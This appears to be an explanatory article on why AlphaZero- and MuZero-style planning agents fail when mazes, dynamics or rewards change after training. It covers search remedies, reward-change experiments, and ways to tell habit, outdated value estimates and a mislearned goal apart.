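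Stepping away from the wall and back wastes two moves, just as bumping into it twice does. With four actions, there are 5,460 sequences of one to six moves, and every one ends in a position that the search rates higher than the square in front of the new gap. A search that always extended the most promising line would try all of these sequences first. AlphaZero's search averages values, so it doesn't follow this order strictly, but stale values still bias it toward these sequences.

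Spreading the simulations evenly doesn't help much either. A full tree only three moves deep takes 84 simulations, and the new gap is seven moves away. Gumbel MuZero's search would have the same problem, since its guarantee of improvement relies on correct values.

Standard AlphaZero also discards its tree after every real move. If the agent walks into the closed gap, it stays on the same square and its network doesn't change, so the next search starts from the same estimates and will usually choose the same move. The agent can repeat this move until the 100 steps run out.

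### A greedy search that can't go in circles

Tamassia and Böhmer kept the stale networks and changed the search in three ways. They call the result Extra-Deep Planning.

- **Greedy selection.** They set the exploration constant to 0, so each simulation follows the moves with the highest average value and the tree grows long and thin.
- **Tree reuse.** After a real move, the program keeps the part of the tree that starts from the agent's new position. If several branches lead to that position, it keeps the deepest.
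- **Blocked loops.** If a simulated action leads to a square already on the current path, the program removes that action from the tree.

Greedy selection is a counterintuitive response to a network that can't be trusted. The argument for it is that a deep tree reaches the changed part of the maze sooner, and that many simulations through one bad line lower its value faster than a few simulations through each of many lines.

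It also makes tree reuse more effective. If the search divides its simulations equally among the moves, the agent keeps only a quarter of the tree after each step, and with 32 simulations per step the stored tree grows to about 43 positions. If 90 percent of the tree lies under the move the agent plays, the stored tree grows towards 320 positions.

Preventing loops removes the thousands of wasteful sequences in the worked example. In a corridor one square wide, the only path left follows the wall to the new gap.

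The new search beat both standard versions in every layout. It solved even the two mazes with both gaps moved, using small simulation budgets. Since the networks were the same, standard AlphaZero failed partly because of how its search used the stale estimates and few simulations.

The researchers then undid the changes one at a time and tested each version in the two reversed mazes. Raising the exploration constant to 1 lowered the score considerably at small budgets and less at large ones. Discarding the tree after each move lowered it more, though this effect also shrank as the budget grew. Allowing loops lowered the score to about zero at every budget, so greedy selection and tree reuse achieved almost nothing without the ban on loops.

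To see why, the researchers took an agent trained on the left-right maze, placed it between the two walls of the right-left maze, and gave it 512 simulations. With loops allowed, the search concentrated on the right-hand corner, near where the gap used to be, and never got past the wall. With loops blocked, the search reached the goal many times and directed most of its simulations there.

This remedy suits mazes well because the agent never needs to visit a square twice. Tamassia points out that it would fail on a slippery floor, where an agent can choose the right action and still slide into a wall. Blocking that action would remove a good move from the tree. The thesis version of the method, which also changes how the program evaluates the tree, failed to beat standard AlphaZero in a 16-by-16 grid with a long dead end and a narrow opening. Its score there began to rise only at the largest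 budget. It did better with a simulated car, where it treats two nearly identical states as a loop.

The thesis also presents a method meant to detect the stale value directly. If the network is right, the discounted value should stay constant along the route it recommends, because each step reduces the value by 5 percent but brings the goal one step closer. Bumping into a wall applies the same 5 percent reduction without bringing the goal closer, so the discounted value falls. With the tolerances used in the mazes, two bumps in a row are enough to signal a change, provided the network's values were accurate initially. The program then subtracts a penalty from the value of the suspect position.

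This version matched or beat standard AlphaZero in all the mazes, but it still scored zero when the left-right maze became the right-left one. So a search can fail to find the way around a change even when two bumps have given clear evidence of it.

### Weighing old values against a new search

Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, keep the old knowledge out of the tree altogether. Their program runs a plain search in an up-to-date model, with random play instead of a value network, and combines the result with the old values only at the end:

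score(a) = α × Q_old(a) + (1 − α) × Q_search(a)

The agent acts purely on the old values when α is 1 and purely on the new search when α is 0. The program chooses α by running short searches in the simulator at several settings. This took 80 seconds in one task, while retraining AlphaZero took almost nine hours.

They prove that the program picks the best action if α times the error in the old values, plus (1 − α) times the error in the search, is at most half the gap between the best and second-best actions. Suppose that gap is 0.2, the old values are off by up to 0.3 and the search by up to 0.05. The condition then holds for any α up to 0.2.

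In practice, nobody knows these errors. The paper derives a limit on the error in the old values from how much the environment has changed, but acknowledges that this limit is extremely loose. For the slipperiest lake tested, with a discount of 0.99, the limit is 13,200, although the score can't exceed 1.

The experiments changed how the environment responds to actions, not where the walls are. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. It trained on ice where it always moved as intended, and then faced ice where it often slipped sideways. In Cart Pole, the researchers changed the gravity or the weight of the pole. In Lunar Lander, they added wind.

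| Change after training | Old values alone | AlphaZero | Plain search | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, moves as intended 83% of the time | 0.830 | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.830 |
| Frozen Lake, moves as intended 33% of the time | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.866 | 0.936 |
| Cart Pole, about five times normal gravity | 22 | 1,920 | 779 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, pole 12 times as heavy | 1,250 | 2,093 | 803 | 1,716 |
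| Lunar Lander, strongest wind | 113 | −253 | −119 | 113 |

On the slipperiest ice, AlphaZero did no better than the old values alone, while a search with no learned knowledge did very well. The combination did slightly better than that search. Under high gravity, AlphaZero's search made up for old values that were almost useless. The Lunar Lander result is weak evidence about the effect of stale knowledge, because AlphaZero scored −286 there even without wind.

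In Lunar Lander, the combination scored the same as the old values in every test, so it apparently made no use of the search. With the heavier pole, it did worse than AlphaZero.

AlphaZero probably fails in Frozen Lake for a different reason than in the maze. Pettet and colleagues report an exploration constant of 50, compared with 0 or 0.1 for the best standard agents in the maze. At 100 simulations with four actions, a constant of 50 gives the prior a weight of 4.8, while ordinary MuZero's weight in Atari is about 0.13. If the prior gives 90 percent to an action worth 0 and 10 percent to an action worth 1, then with a weight of 4.8 the policy that the visits approximate gives the better action only 12 percent. If that constant applied in Frozen Lake, the search could hardly correct a stale prior.

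Both remedies need a correct model of the changed environment. A frozen MuZero agent would not have one, because it learned its model in the old environment. In the maze, it would presumably simulate walking through the closed gap, and more simulations would not reveal the mistake. Ignoring the prior is also riskier for MuZero, since He and colleagues found that in two of their three tasks its model was too inaccurate for search without a prior.

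### A habit, an outdated estimate or a different goal

An agent that keeps walking to the old gap may be repeating a habit stored in the policy prior. It may be using an outdated estimate of what leads to the goal, stored in the value network. Or training may have given it a different final goal from the one its designers intended, such as reaching a certain place whether or not it holds a reward.

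These explanations predict the same behaviour in an unchanged maze, but not when the budget grows or the reward moves.

| | If the acting budget grows | If the reward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of action | The search increasingly overrules the habit. Removing the prior ends it at any budget. | The agent repeats the old route at tiny budgets and changes course as the search gets longer. |
| Outdated estimate | Little changes until the search gets past the misleading squares. Removing the prior is not enough. | The agent heads for the old location until its simulations reach the new reward or show that the old one is gone. |
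| Different final goal | The agent reaches its own goal more efficiently. | The agent keeps pursuing the old target even when it can predict that this earns nothing. |

An outdated value estimate best explains the maze results. Removing the prior did not solve the problem, and longer standard searches barely helped, but a search that got past the misleading squares reached the goal with the same network. A habit in the learned policy may also have contributed in the mazes where removing the prior raised the score.

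The maze tests can't show whether the agent learned a final goal other than reaching the reward, because only the walls moved. The reward was in the bottom right corner during training and in every test, so an agent that had learned to seek the reward would take the same route as one that had learned to seek that corner.

Moving the reward would distinguish those two, but a small simulation budget makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose the agent is two steps from the old goal, and the reward is now five steps away in another direction. The value network still rates the agent's position at 0.95², or 0.90. Even if the search finds the new reward, that is worth only 0.95⁵, or 0.77. The agent may walk to the old goal even though its search has found the real reward. An outdated value estimate would explain this behavior as well as a different goal would.

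### Experiments that change the reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, changed a reward for MuZero, borrowing the idea from experiments on planning in people and animals. They used Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. They added a second place to finish, at the bottom of the valley. The hilltop paid 4 and the valley 2, so MuZero learned to climb.

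The researchers then cut the hilltop reward to 1 and let the agent train only in a small area near the top that it could not leave. There it could learn that the hilltop reward had fallen, but it could not practise going anywhere else. Finally, they let it train everywhere and measured how soon it went to the valley from a starting point between the two.

An ideal planner would switch immediately, because it has already learned the way to the valley. Its regret, which counts training steps weighted by the share of tests it fails, would be 0. MuZero's regret was 2,240 at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for an agent that learned action values without a model. MuZero therefore reused some of what it had learned, but it did not switch by planning alone.

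MuZero had 50 simulations per step, and doubling this to 100 made little difference, as expected if its value estimates were outdated. The trip takes roughly 80 to 120 steps, so a search of this size will usually stop long before reaching either finish and rely on the value network, which learned most of its estimates when the hilltop gave a reward of 4.

van Seijen and colleagues suggest a related cause, which is that parts of MuZero learn to predict what happens under its current policy. They tested this idea with simple table-based agents. An agent whose model predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680. With a model that predicted the outcome of five steps under the old policy, the regret rose to 34,770.

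MuZero kept training throughout, so this experiment measures how quickly it adapts, not how a frozen network behaves. The agent eventually switched to the valley, so further training could overcome any preference it had for the hilltop.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues come closer to a frozen test in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021). They trained AlphaZero-like programs on one version of a board game and tested them on another without retraining. One pair was Hex and Misère Hex, in which a player who connects the two sides loses. Each transferred program played 300 games against a program trained on the new version.

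When the winning condition or board shape changed, the transferred programs rarely won much more than 0 percent of their games. Changing the board size did far less harm, and some programs trained on a small board won every game on a larger one. Old estimates can evidently remain useful after a change, as long as the positions that were good before are still good.

The Hex result fits all three explanations. A program might lose at Misère Hex because it repeats connecting moves, because it rates connected positions as wins, or because connecting has become its goal. Soemers and colleagues report results for each pair of games but not for different search budgets, so they don't show whether longer searches would correct the mistake. Another 20 hours of training on the new version helped many programs, but a few still won close to 0 percent of their games, including some whose winning condition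 had changed.

Nobody seems to have published the more direct experiment of freezing an AlphaZero or MuZero network, moving only the reward, and testing budgets from one simulation upwards. The mazes would suit it well. Running the agent with and without the prior could show whether its mistakes come from habit or from an outdated estimate.

Even this experiment might not identify a different final goal in AlphaZero. Its search adds up the rewards the simulator returns, so a long enough search should follow the new reward even if the network favours something else. A different goal stored in the network would show mainly in searches with few simulations, where it is hardest to tell from an outdated value estimate.
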